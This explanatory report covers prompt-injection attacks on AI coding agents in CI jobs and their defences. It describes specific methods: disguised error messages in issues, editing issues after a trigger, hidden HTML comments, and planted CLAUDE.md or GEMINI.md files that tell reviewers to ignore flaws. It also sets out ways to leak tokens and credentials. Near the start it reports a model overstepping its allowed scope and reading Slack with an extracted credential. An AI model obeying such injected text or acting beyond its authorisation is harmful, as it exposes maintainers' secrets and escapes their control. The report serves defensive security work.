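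In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to overstep in early tests, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49. Maintainers should therefore state limits explicitly in an agent's standing instruction, though this doesn't bring the rate to zero. Without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in these scenarios. The only reply it could get was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. CI jobs often run when nobody is there to answer such a request.

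The results from ordinary work are less worrying. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, covers a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of AISI's ranking. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's count amounts to one flag in about 1,600 tasks. Both rankings can be correct, because a routine coding task seldom leaves a model without a permitted way to continue.

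Sorting issues is closer to routine coding than to a hacking exercise, so the low rate probably fits octo-org/shop better. In one flagged case, however, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. Socket also notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, despite fewer overall.

The triage job makes this kind of mistake possible because its token also satisfies the trust policy of the role that uploads the website. Suppose a customer reports that the checkout button leads nowhere. The agent finds a misspelt address in the page, reads the upload role's name in the public workflow file, assumes that role and corrects the live website. The customer asked for nothing improper, and the maintainers might be pleased with the repair, but nobody authorized the agent to change the site.

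## Three cases in which the identity was valid and the action was not

Between June and August 2026, researchers at three security companies published attacks on coding agents in CI jobs. Each attack began, like the one by quietfox88, with an issue in a public repository. The jobs were genuine and ran the workflows their owners had set up, but the agents did things nobody responsible for those jobs had authorized.

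GMO Flatt Security, Pillar Security and Noma Security, which reported these cases, all sell products or services for securing AI systems, so they have a reason to make such findings sound serious. Anthropic and Google changed their software after receiving the reports about their products, which is good evidence that those defects were real. When the press covered Noma's report in July, GitHub had made no such change, and some developers denied that the report described a vulnerability.

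### Claude Code Action: a bot's name and an edited issue

Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a CI job. It edits repositories through a GitHub App, a kind of bot account that administrators install with a chosen set of permissions. By default, Anthropic's app can read and change a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

The action gets the app's credential through the same kind of exchange that octo-org/shop uses for AWS. Here the job sends its OIDC token to Anthropic's backend, which returns a temporary credential with write access to the repository.

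To keep strangers from directing an agent with that much access, Anthropic's action checked that the actor could write to the repository before continuing. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an exception that undid this check. If the actor's name had the ending that GitHub gives to apps, the action let it through without looking up its permissions.

The exception was unsafe because anybody can register an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository, even if no administrator has installed it there. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the actor was human. Anthropic used the other, called agent mode, to sort issues in its own repositories.

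RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security wrote an issue that looked like an error message and contained instructions. Claude followed them to try to recover from the supposed error. It read the job's environment variables and copied them into the issue, where anybody could see them. The variables included the web address and temporary password that a job uses to request its OIDC token.

An attacker with those two values could use their own computer to request a token, send it to Anthropic's backend and receive the app's write credential. GitHub's signature would be genuine and the token's claims would correctly describe the job, although the job had not made the request. Anthropic's repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

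RyotaK reported the bot exception on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16 by blocking apps from triggering the job by default. This was an ordinary mistake about who could trigger the job, but the agent made it serious. Without an agent to act on it, the attacker's issue would have been only text.

The other route that RyotaK found needed no bot, because any GitHub user could trigger Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. Anthropic warned in its documentation that giving all users this access was risky, and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK objected that permission to label issues also allows editing issues that other people wrote.

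An attacker could use that permission by first opening an issue that got the triage agent to include the job's GITHUB_TOKEN in its summary, which the action published by default. The attacker would then wait for a trusted person to open an issue asking Claude for help, and use the stolen token to rewrite that issue before Claude fetched it. Because the trusted person had write access, the action's actor check would pass and the agent would start. Claude would then read the attacker's text as the trusted person's, and could leak the values needed for the OIDC exchange.

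The GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the triage job ends, so the attacker needs a suitable issue to appear while that job is still running. RyotaK gives no figure for how often the attack would work.

Anthropic fixed these problems in several rounds between February and April. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger, and it no longer publishes the summary by default. Anthropic also removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude starts. It rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. On February 17, somebody exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding agent.

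RyotaK recommends version 1.0.94 or later but still advises against letting strangers trigger the action. He has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's restrictions on commands. Four days after his article, Microsoft (2026) described a related vulnerability in the action's file-reading tool that might let an attacker steer the agent toward sensitive files on the runner. Removing a secret from places where commands can find it may therefore not be enough to protect it.

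### The actor and the author

In the edited-issue route, the actor check correctly found that a trusted person had triggered the run. The mistake was to treat that as evidence about the text, which by then had a different author.

The same mistake could defeat a trust policy at octo-org/shop that accepts only maintainers as actors. Suppose the triage job starts when somebody adds the label "investigate". quietfox88 opens a harmless crash report, and mira-dev reads it and adds the label. While the runner is starting, quietfox88 adds the paragraph about yesterday's logs to his issue. GitHub signs a token that names mira-dev as the actor, AWS accepts it, and the agent reads a paragraph that mira-dev has never seen.

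quietfox88 needs no stolen token for this, because GitHub lets people edit their own issues. He might not even need the edit. If mira-dev labels a long report after reading only the first half, the token is the same.

Anthropic's remedy of ignoring later edits closes the gap between the trigger and the agent's reading, provided the software gets the trigger time right. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes an error in how version 1.0.185 determined that time for labels. The action checked the permissions of the person in the original event, but it took the cutoff time from the newest event in the issue's history in which anybody had added the same label. Adding the label again could therefore move the cutoff forward, so that the action treated comments made after the approved event as earlier ones. CodeAnt AI, which also sells security software,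 concludes that the permission check and the cutoff must use the same event.

The gap also affects files. Debian's *CVE-2026-47751*, a public vulnerability record, describes a flaw in versions of Claude Code Action before 1.0.74. When a privileged user asked Claude to look at a stranger's pull request, the action fetched the stranger's branch and loaded a settings file from it. That file could make the runner execute the stranger's code and expose the job's secrets. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and includes a thank-you on Claude Code's behalf to the person who reported it, so Anthropic evidently accepted the finding.

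If the privileged user made the request in a comment, the job would have started on the default branch and then fetched the stranger's branch. A trust policy that accepted only main would therefore have accepted a job running unmerged code.

### Gemini CLI: an allowlist that the program ignored

Google used Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent, to triage issues in the agent's own public repository. The triage job logged in to Google Cloud through Workload Identity Federation, Google's version of the token exchange.

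*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a file that Google's login action leaves on the runner, which later steps of the job use to obtain cloud credentials. The file contains the temporary password for requesting GitHub's token, but no permanent key. Anyone who copied the file while the job was running could request the token, exchange it for cloud credentials, and act as the job's Google Cloud service account.

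The workflow file appeared to prevent this with an allowlist, which was meant to limit the agent to one tool for reading files and one command for printing text. However, the workflow used an old name for the setting. Gemini CLI had since renamed it, so it ignored the list without stopping the job. Because the workflow also approved every tool call automatically, Gemini CLI fell back on a rule that allowed any command.

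Google had recently fixed a closely related flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack*, earlier versions ignored allowlists whenever automatic approval was on, and version 0.39.1 fixed this on April 24. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, found that the fix covered only allowlists that used the new name. In version 0.46.0, the latest when he wrote, the triage workflow's allowlist still had no effect.

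A reviewer of the workflow file would have approved two harmless-looking tools, but the job would have run with an unrestricted shell. The assumption that reviewed code does only what its reviewers accepted was therefore false before the model had even read an issue. Nobody could have detected the problem from GitHub's token, because none of its claims record which version of Gemini CLI a job runs or how that version interprets its settings.

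The damage would also have gone beyond the job's own account. Google's setup script gave the service account a role that let it impersonate every other service account in the same cloud project. One of those accounts had Editor rights, which allow changes to most of a project's contents. The script was part of Google's published instructions for running Gemini CLI in GitHub workflows, so other organisations may have created the same role in their own projects.

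Lisichkin's first attempt used only the two tools on the list. He tried to make the agent read the file and print the password into the public job log in small pieces, because GitHub hides secrets it recognises in the log. The password has more than 3,000 characters, and the agent printed about 900 before losing track. The attacker also had to use the password before the job ended, because GitHub stops accepting it then, despite the six-hour expiry written into it. With unrestricted commands, the agent could send the whole file at once and then keep the job running for a few more minutes while the attacker used the password.

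Lisichkin demonstrated the complete attack in a copy of Google's workflow, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. He relaxed it so that the agent would reliably try the command. The test shows that the allowlist and the role offered no protection, but not how often Gemini would have tried the command under Google's own instructions. Lisichkin argues that a determined attacker could practise on a copy until a text worked. This is plausible because the workflow is public, but the article gives no success rate to support it.

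A member of Google's vulnerability reward programme confirmed that the real service account had the excessive role. Google also explained that the project was a sandbox it had created only for Gemini CLI's triage automation. An attacker with Editor rights would have controlled that project, but this would not in itself have given them access to Google's other systems. An organisation that ran the setup script in a project with customer data would have had more to lose.

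Pillar reported the flaw on June 11 and saw the first fixes on June 17. Google restored the restriction on tools and hid the credentials file from the agent. It also changed the setup script so that the service account can no longer impersonate the others. That change would have limited the damage even if an agent had found a new way to read the file.

### GitLost: private content in a public comment

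The GitLost attack did not require anyone to copy a credential. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which turns plain-language instructions into CI jobs, during the product's preview period. The product became generally available on October 28, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue in the style of a sales executive with questions after a customer meeting. They asked, among other things, what a private repository's README, the project's introductory file, contained. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents under the issue.

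GitHub had safeguards against such leaks. Levi says they stopped working as intended when he reworded the request to look like a continuation of the list. Noma found that wording by repeatedly trying variations, so the successful run does not measure how often the attack works. The private file was a test document of two short lines in the researchers' own repository.

The strongest criticism concerns how the agent got access to the private repository. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which declare only read access to the repository where the workflow runs. The wider access came from a personal access token, a stored key that carries some of a person's own permissions. The researchers had created this token and given it access to the private repository. Developers who commented on the demonstration argued that this was the researchers' choice and that GitHub couldn't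 prevent it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the case largely as one of excessive permissions.

GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports the critics on the default, stating that agentic workflows cannot read other repositories unless somebody configures a token for it. But GitHub's *Token Reference* lists one such token, a secret that the product uses automatically if it exists, and GitHub confirms that the workflow file does not have to mention it. A reviewer could therefore approve a file with narrow, read-only permissions without learning that the agent can read many of the organization's repositories.

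The demonstration shows that a read-only credential can cause a leak when the agent also has a public place to write, a combination also present in octo-org/shop. The evidence is limited to the configuration it used, so it doesn't show that a stranger could read private repositories in every organization that uses the product.

The assignment is another example of the actor and the author being different. A stranger normally can't assign an issue in somebody else's repository, so a project member or an automation has to do it. GitHub then records whoever assigned the issue as the actor, even though the stranger wrote the text.

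The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had neither answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, nor added the warning that Noma had proposed for its documentation. In June, before Noma published, GitHub had removed one reason for storing personal tokens. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that the job's built-in GITHUB_TOKEN was now enough to run the product. That token is limited to one repository, so with it alone the agent could not have read the private file. Organisations that want an agent to read several repositories still need a broader credential, for which GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends a GitHub App, whose tokens the system replaces automatically.

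### What expiry and key-bound tokens can repair

Automatically replacing the token would not have helped in GitLost, because the agent misused a valid token inside the job and the token never left it. In the attacks on Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI, the agent misused its tools and sent out values that let an outsider steal credentials and use them from his own machine.

The difference matters because most improvements to CI credentials address theft. Short lifetimes are the main example. They hampered Lisichkin's first attempt, because a password that stops working when the job ends is of little use to someone who has less than a third of it. They also make the attack through an edited issue harder, because the attacker has little time to use the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN.

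A short credential lifetime helps less once the attacker has prepared the next step. Adding a malicious change to a repository takes seconds, and the change remains after the credential expires. In GitLost, the agent needed its token only long enough to read one file, and the comment would still have been public even if the token had expired a second later.

Binding a token to a cryptographic key is a stronger defence against theft. The credentials in the two thefts were bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. To get a key-bound token, the client generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The client then signs a short message with the private key for each request, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. Somebody who copies only the token can't produce the signature.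 The internet standard DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works this way.

To stop the two thefts, the binding would have to begin early in the exchange. Both attacks took the password for requesting OIDC tokens out of the job. If GitHub bound only the OIDC token, a thief with that password could request a new token and have GitHub bind it to his own key. GitHub would have to bind the password as well, and the cloud service or Anthropic's backend would have to bind the credential it issues at the end.

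The private key would also have to be stored where the agent can't read it. An agent that can run any command on the runner could send out a key file as easily as it sent out Google's credentials file. A separate process or a hardware component could hold the key and sign on request without revealing it.

Even then, the agent could request signatures for harmful actions. In the Gemini CLI attack, the attacker could have used the issue to tell the agent to perform the exchange on the runner and use the cloud credential there. This would have been harder, because the attacker would have had to work through the agent and finish before the job ended. But Google Cloud would still have received requests from the right machine with the right key.

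Key binding therefore has no effect on quietfox88's attack. The triage job in octo-org/shop would sign the request for the logs with its own key, then post them. Key binding also has no effect on GitLost, where the party meant to use the token already had it.

### Whether a stricter trust policy would have helped

Another possible fix is to have the credential issuer check more of the existing claims. The results differ across the three cases because the actor did not always write the text.

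| Attack | Account that triggered the run | Author of the harmful text | Would a stricter policy on existing claims have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action, bot | the attacker's app | the attacker | yes, by checking the actor |
| Claude Code Action, edited issue | a trusted person | the attacker | no, unless it also refused that person's genuine requests |
| Gemini CLI | a stranger | the same stranger | only by refusing all strangers' issues |
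| GitLost | whoever assigned the issue | a stranger | no, because the job used a stored token |

In the bot attack, GitHub's token would have listed the attacker's app as the actor. Anthropic's backend could have checked whether that account had write access to the repository and refused to issue the credential. This check would also apply to a thief who requests the token from another computer, whereas the action's own check runs only inside the job.

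For the edited issue, the same lookup would have returned a person with write access. The repository, workflow, event and actor were all the same as they would have been without the edit. Anthropic could have refused credentials to all jobs triggered by issues and comments, but people use the action by asking for help there. Anthropic's fix instead compares the time of the edit with the time of the trigger, and GitHub's documented claims don't include the time of an edit.

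Google Cloud can test any claim in GitHub's token, so Google could have refused credentials when the event was an issue or the actor was a stranger. But the triage job would then have lost its Google Cloud login for most of the issues it was meant to sort. Giving the job a narrower role was the better remedy, and it didn't require Google to decide which strangers to trust.

GitLost involved no trust policy decision, because the agent's wider access came from a stored token that needed no exchange. An organization could replace that token with a service that issues read access to other repositories only after checking the job's claims. If the service accepted jobs triggered by the organization's members, it would have accepted a job that a member started by assigning the stranger's issue. If it refused every job started by an issue, it would have prevented the leak, but it would also have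 kept the agent from using other repositories to answer a colleague's question.

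## How common exposed agent workflows are, and how often attacks succeed

The attacks on Claude Code Action, Gemini CLI and GitHub Agentic Workflows show what a stranger's text can do to a job with a valid identity, but not how many projects are open to such attacks, how often an attempt works, or how many people try. Three research groups published measurements in 2026, each mainly of one of these quantities. Readers can easily confuse them, for example by taking "496 exploitable workflows" to mean 496 break-ins.

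### Exposed workflows

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that checks workflow files for ways outsiders' text could cause harm. It uses taint analysis, an established method for following untrusted data through software. The program marks the text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title and body, draws a graph of where each value in the workflow can go next, and follows the marked text through the graph.

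TaintAWI flags a workflow if the marked text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, as in octo-org/shop. It also flags one if the text reaches any language model and a later script uses the model's answer in a command that changes something. Nobody can calculate which part of an answer an outsider influenced, so the program treats the whole answer as untrusted. Finally, it discards every path blocked by an effective access check, such as a list of permitted users. A prompt instruction to ignore injections doesn't count as a check.

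The researchers scanned 13,392 workflows that use at least one AI action. They found a path from outsiders' text in 881 of them, and access checks blocked 362 of these. They reviewed the other 519 by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows scanned. Nobody had previously reported 343 of the 496.

Of the 496, 393 use GitHub's AI Inference action, which mostly just sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The other 103, less than 0.8% of the workflows scanned, pass the text to an agent with tools, like the triage agent in octo-org/shop. Some of the 393 are copies of a GitHub template for summarising new issues. The template pasted the model's answer straight into a shell command, which allowed script injection. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 flagged workflows still used the old version.

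"Confirmed" here means the researchers read the workflow and concluded that an outsider could exploit it. They didn't attack the projects, so the 3.7% doesn't measure how often a model would follow an attacker's instructions. Maintainers responded about 26 cases and had accepted or fixed 24 of them, which suggests the findings were sound.

The count may also be too low. TaintAWI mainly follows text that the workflow file puts into the prompt. It would probably miss workflows built the way Wang and colleagues recommend, which pass the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. But the agent would still read text written by a stranger. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that when a Claude Code workflow accepts any user, an attacker can almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token, even if Claude fetches the text itself.

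Claude Code Action appears in 5,212 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues collected but in only 13 of the confirmed cases. The action's default check on who triggers the job explains part of the difference, and agents that fetch their own text could explain another part.

Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws. His December 2025 disclosure described the same weakness in workflows built on Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and AI Inference. He tested it on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository. An issue about a broken login button ended with instructions to write two keys into the issue's text, and the agent did so. Google fixed the flaw within four days of his report. Aikido says the weakness affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it doesn't say how many companies it examined, so the figure doesn't show how common the weakness is.

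### Write access and identity tokens

None of the three research groups reports how many exposed jobs could request an OIDC token. The closest figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that an attacker could influence an operation that writes to GitHub or calls its API in 391 of the 496 confirmed cases (79%). These operations include adding labels and editing other people's issues, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs could change a project's code.

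Somebody with the researchers' data should be able to produce the missing count by searching the 496 files for `id-token: write`. TaintAWI already records the permissions that each workflow and job declares, and this is one of them.

Until then there are only scattered examples. The Gemini CLI job that Daelman tested had access to a Google Cloud token, which he says the same method could have leaked. Claude Code Action exchanges an OIDC token for its GitHub credential by default, so some of the 13 confirmed cases that use it can probably request OIDC tokens. Exposure and cloud identity do occur together, but these examples are too few to estimate how often.

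### Success in live tests

Finding out whether an attack on an exposed workflow would succeed requires running the workflow. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, did this on GitHub's real CI system. For each run, they created a new repository, installed a workflow, and submitted a malicious issue or pull request. They then checked the result, for example whether a token had appeared in a comment, and deleted the repository. For attacks meant to make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the outcome and the researchers checked its verdicts.

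Three existing simulators, which imitate an agent's tools, missed most of the attacks that worked when run on GitHub. Of 14 such test cases, the best simulator predicted four and the other two predicted none. The simulators lacked files that exist on a real runner, such as the copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN that GitHub's standard checkout step can leave on disk.

The tests ran eleven attacks against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. The attack worked on at least one model in 15 of them. In four of those 15, the only harm was a higher bill for the owner, caused by an enormous pull request description.

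The most serious failure involved configuration files. Coding agents look in a repository for a file of standing instructions, called `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md` depending on the product. A job that reviews a pull request usually fetches the proposed version of the repository, including any instruction file an outsider has added. The agent then follows that file as if the project's owners had written it, although nobody has merged it.

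In one test, a pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added a `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for the reviewer, Claude, not to comment on such comparisons because another team checked them. Claude didn't mention the flaw, but found it when the researchers left out the file.

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out the billing attacks and two other tests of Cline's agent.

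| Model | Text in an issue or pull request description | Text in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

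The outcome often depended on where the researchers put the text. An instruction to reveal Google's API key failed in every run when they put it in the pull request description, but worked in every run on all three Gemini models when they put it in `GEMINI.md`. The model mattered too, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused the instruction in both places.

The attacker in octo-org/shop can't use the configuration-file attack, because an issue adds no files to the repository. Six of the 23 combinations used an issue, and only one of those worked. In that case Cline's agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, published a list of the owner's private repositories. Attempts to obtain the GITHUB_TOKEN through an issue failed against all three agents tested.

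That is mildly reassuring for the maintainers of octo-org/shop, but none of the eleven attacks made a request as close to the agent's assigned task as quietfox88's. An issue that asks an agent to encode and post a token is openly suspicious, while quietfox88 asks the triage agent to look up errors, which is its job.

The numbers also don't measure how often attackers succeed in general, because the researchers chose the attacks and the workflows. For Gemini, they changed the event that starts the job so that the job had access to secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning. They also ran each test only five times per model. By their calculation, an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 57%.

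Other researchers' attacks have succeeded without configuration files. *Comment and Control*, which Guan published in April 2026, describes credential theft from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's agent. Isbarov and colleagues say the attack used pull request titles, issue text and hidden comments. This is evidence that ordinary text could defeat three vendors' products, but the demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed either.

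### Attacks found on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden messages to AI agents. Authors can hide text by putting it in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives with the rest of the text. About 95 million of the items make up a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened from June to September 2026. The rest came from an incomplete archive going back to August 2025.

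Hidden text was common, with 4.9 million examples, but little of it addressed an agent. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 candidates. The researchers removed 60% of the candidates because the text came from the projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. They read the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Usual writer |
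|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | project members and leads |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 (16%) | project members and contributors |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 (15%) | project members and contributors |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 (2%) | people with no link to the project |

The second language model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. When the researchers read the items by hand, they agreed with only 32 of those labels and found 11 more attacks among items the model had put in a different category. Relying on the model's labels would have meant reporting more than twenty times too many attacks.

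Most hidden messages were part of routine project work. In one project, agents post a hidden message to claim an issue so that two of them don't work on it at once. An outsider who can comment could post the same message. The researchers found 47 messages of this kind that recorded an approval or a skipped check, but no attack that copied a project's real format. They didn't test whether the software that reads these messages checks who wrote them.

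The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine were in issues, and 17 addressed a project's triage agent. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently studied the workflow.

There were fewer than 43 attackers, because one account wrote eleven of the attacks, all in its own repositories. Those eleven asked any agent that came to fix the issue to "star" the account's other projects and follow the account. Some of the other attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked, and Nakibly and Babo counted them because those services can receive real secrets.

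Since the search covered only hidden text, 43 is a minimum. The request by quietfox88 is in plain view and would not have counted.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five newer models, with imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of them at least in part, and the other four models carried out none. Seven of the eight were attacks on triage agents, which is a concern because a small, fast model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the experiment couldn't show whether a multi-step attack would have succeeded.

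### From exposure to harm

Multiplying these figures together, such as the 3.7% exposure rate and the 19% attack success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna, would give a meaningless result, because attackers don't choose workflows at random and few of the exposed workflows may run that model. In the sample from Nakibly and Babo, 19 of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of six large technology companies. A well-known project should therefore expect far more attempts than average, while octo-org/shop may see none.

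The Codex labelling workflow, which passes each new issue to a model, is one of the few covered by several kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues classified it as exploitable, and OpenAI acknowledged their report. In April 2026, two issues in the Codex repository contained hidden instructions aimed at a triage agent. One issue's instructions, presented as an update to the labelling task, were to contact an outside server and print some of the job's environment variables. GPT-5.6 Luna followed them in the replay. But Nakibly and Babo don't report what OpenAI's own agent did with either issue, so their account doesn't establish that either attack succeeded.

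### The Cline incident

An attack on Cline did cause documented harm. Cline distributes the command-line version of its coding agent through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17, 2026, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0. According to the OSV advisory (2026), the attacker had added one line, which installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the rest of the package matched the previous release. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident didn't affect Cline's code editor extensions.

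The attack had begun with an agent that read issues. Wang and colleagues, citing an analysis by the security company Snyk, describe a prompt injection through an issue, followed by cache poisoning. CI jobs can save downloaded files in a cache so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. An attacker who controls one job may be able to plant altered files there, which a more privileged job then runs. In this case, the privileged job released Cline's software. Isbarov and colleagues, who cite Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), also describe prompt injection leading to cache poisoning and credential theft.

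None of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo list was in Cline's repository, although their archive data covers February. The attacker may have written in plain view, or the archive may have missed the issue. Either way, attacks that are rare in their data can still happen elsewhere.

Cline revoked the stolen token and moved its npm publishing to OIDC, which doesn't use a permanent npm token that an attacker could copy. It also removed the AI triage workflow, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

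It is less clear whether Cline adopted OIDC before or after the attack. The advisory says publishing "now uses" OIDC, which suggests Cline introduced it afterwards. But Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, wrote the day after the attack that a long-lived token had apparently let the attacker bypass a trusted publishing process that Cline already had. If he is right, OIDC gave little protection while the old token still worked, and revoking that token was the more important fix.

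OIDC also doesn't protect against a poisoned cache. An attacker's files running inside the release job could, like any other code there, request a genuine identity token and publish a package during the run. Removing the triage workflow closed the attacker's way in, but another agent that reads strangers' issues and can write to a cache the release job uses could reopen it.

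## Claims that name the agent, the person behind it and the task

GitHub's token for the triage job identifies a repository, a commit and an event, but it doesn't show that a language model will choose the commands. Engineers and researchers have proposed claims that would name the agent, the person it acts for, the model it uses or the task its owners gave it. Most of the proposals extend OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use a service with somebody else's permission. OpenID Connect, the standard behind GitHub's tokens, also builds on OAuth.

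Before relying on such a claim, a cloud service needs to know who asserts it, what that party can observe, and whether the claim stays true if something steers the agent away from its assigned task. If steering makes the claim false, the service receives a false statement with a valid signature. A claim that stays true may still not help, because it may have the same value in harmless and harmful runs. A claim could expose quietfox88's attack only if it differed between his plain crash report and the copy with the extra paragraph.

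In the function *f(w, m, x, s)*, the two runs have the same workflow *w* and model version *m*, and only the text *x* is known to change. Most of the proposed claims depend only on *w* and *m*, so they have the same value in both runs, however honest the signer is.

### Who acts, and for whom

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the OAuth Token Exchange standard, RFC 8693, in 2020. It describes how a program can trade one token for another, and it includes an `act` claim that identifies a party acting for someone else. If Alice asks an AI assistant to book a trip, the token's `sub` claim identifies Alice, whose permission counts, and `act` identifies the assistant, which makes the request. One `act` claim can contain another, so a token can also record that the assistant passed the work to a booking tool. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable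 Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking such a chain.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the `act` claim. The claim would contain the agent's identifier, the authority that manages that identifier and, preferably, a type such as `ai_agent`. Many services now infer who is acting from the registered application that obtained the token. McGuinness argues that this inference fails when several agents share one registration.

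CI jobs have a similar problem, because any step in a job can request a token and GitHub puts the same claims in each one. GitHub could truthfully add an `act` claim for the agent only if it could tell which program in the job had requested the token.

It is also unclear whom the triage agent acts for. Alice gave her assistant an instruction, but nobody on the shop's team asked the triage agent to handle this issue. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) treats an agent triggered by an event as autonomous. Such an agent's token would usually name the agent as the subject and have no `act` claim, so it would not identify any person.

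GitHub could instead name quietfox88 as the subject, since he opened the issue. AWS could then check whether quietfox88 may read the logs, and refuse the request. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which the compiler uses the permission of the person who made the request. The check would stop the leak, but also the lookup for every honest stranger. If GitHub named octo-org as the subject, both of quietfox88's issues would get the credential. The `act` format works with either choice, and McGuinness leaves the rules about who may act for whom to each deployment.

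A companion draft at the IETF would have each actor in a chain sign a record of its own participation and of the target it authorized. This would make it harder to forge a chain or to deny having taken part. A steered agent could still sign an accurate record.

Another way to name a person is to have her sign the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies the user, an agent-ID token describes the agent, and a delegation token, which the user signs, connects the two. The delegation token has an expiry date or a way to revoke it, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal and limits on its scope.

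This works well for Alice, who knows what she wants when she signs. But the maintainer mira-dev would have to sign before anyone had written the issues that the agent will handle. Her signature would show that she delegated issue triage, and it would remain genuine after quietfox88 steered the agent. AWS would be wrong to treat it as her consent to publishing the logs. She could approve each run, but an issue may arrive while she is asleep. South and colleagues also warn that people who see too many permission prompts start to approve them without reading them.

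A signed delegation establishes who is responsible for the agent. After a leak, customers and investigators would know which maintainer had authorized the agent. GitHub's `actor` claim doesn't show this when a stranger starts the run.

### What the agent is

OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposed extension of the standard that GitHub uses, would describe the agent in claims such as its model and version. Raut's drafts briefly went further. The May 12, 2026 version included a model identifier, a hash of the agent's configuration, and evidence about the hardware the agent runs on. The hash is a short value computed from the configuration, and it changes if the configuration changes.

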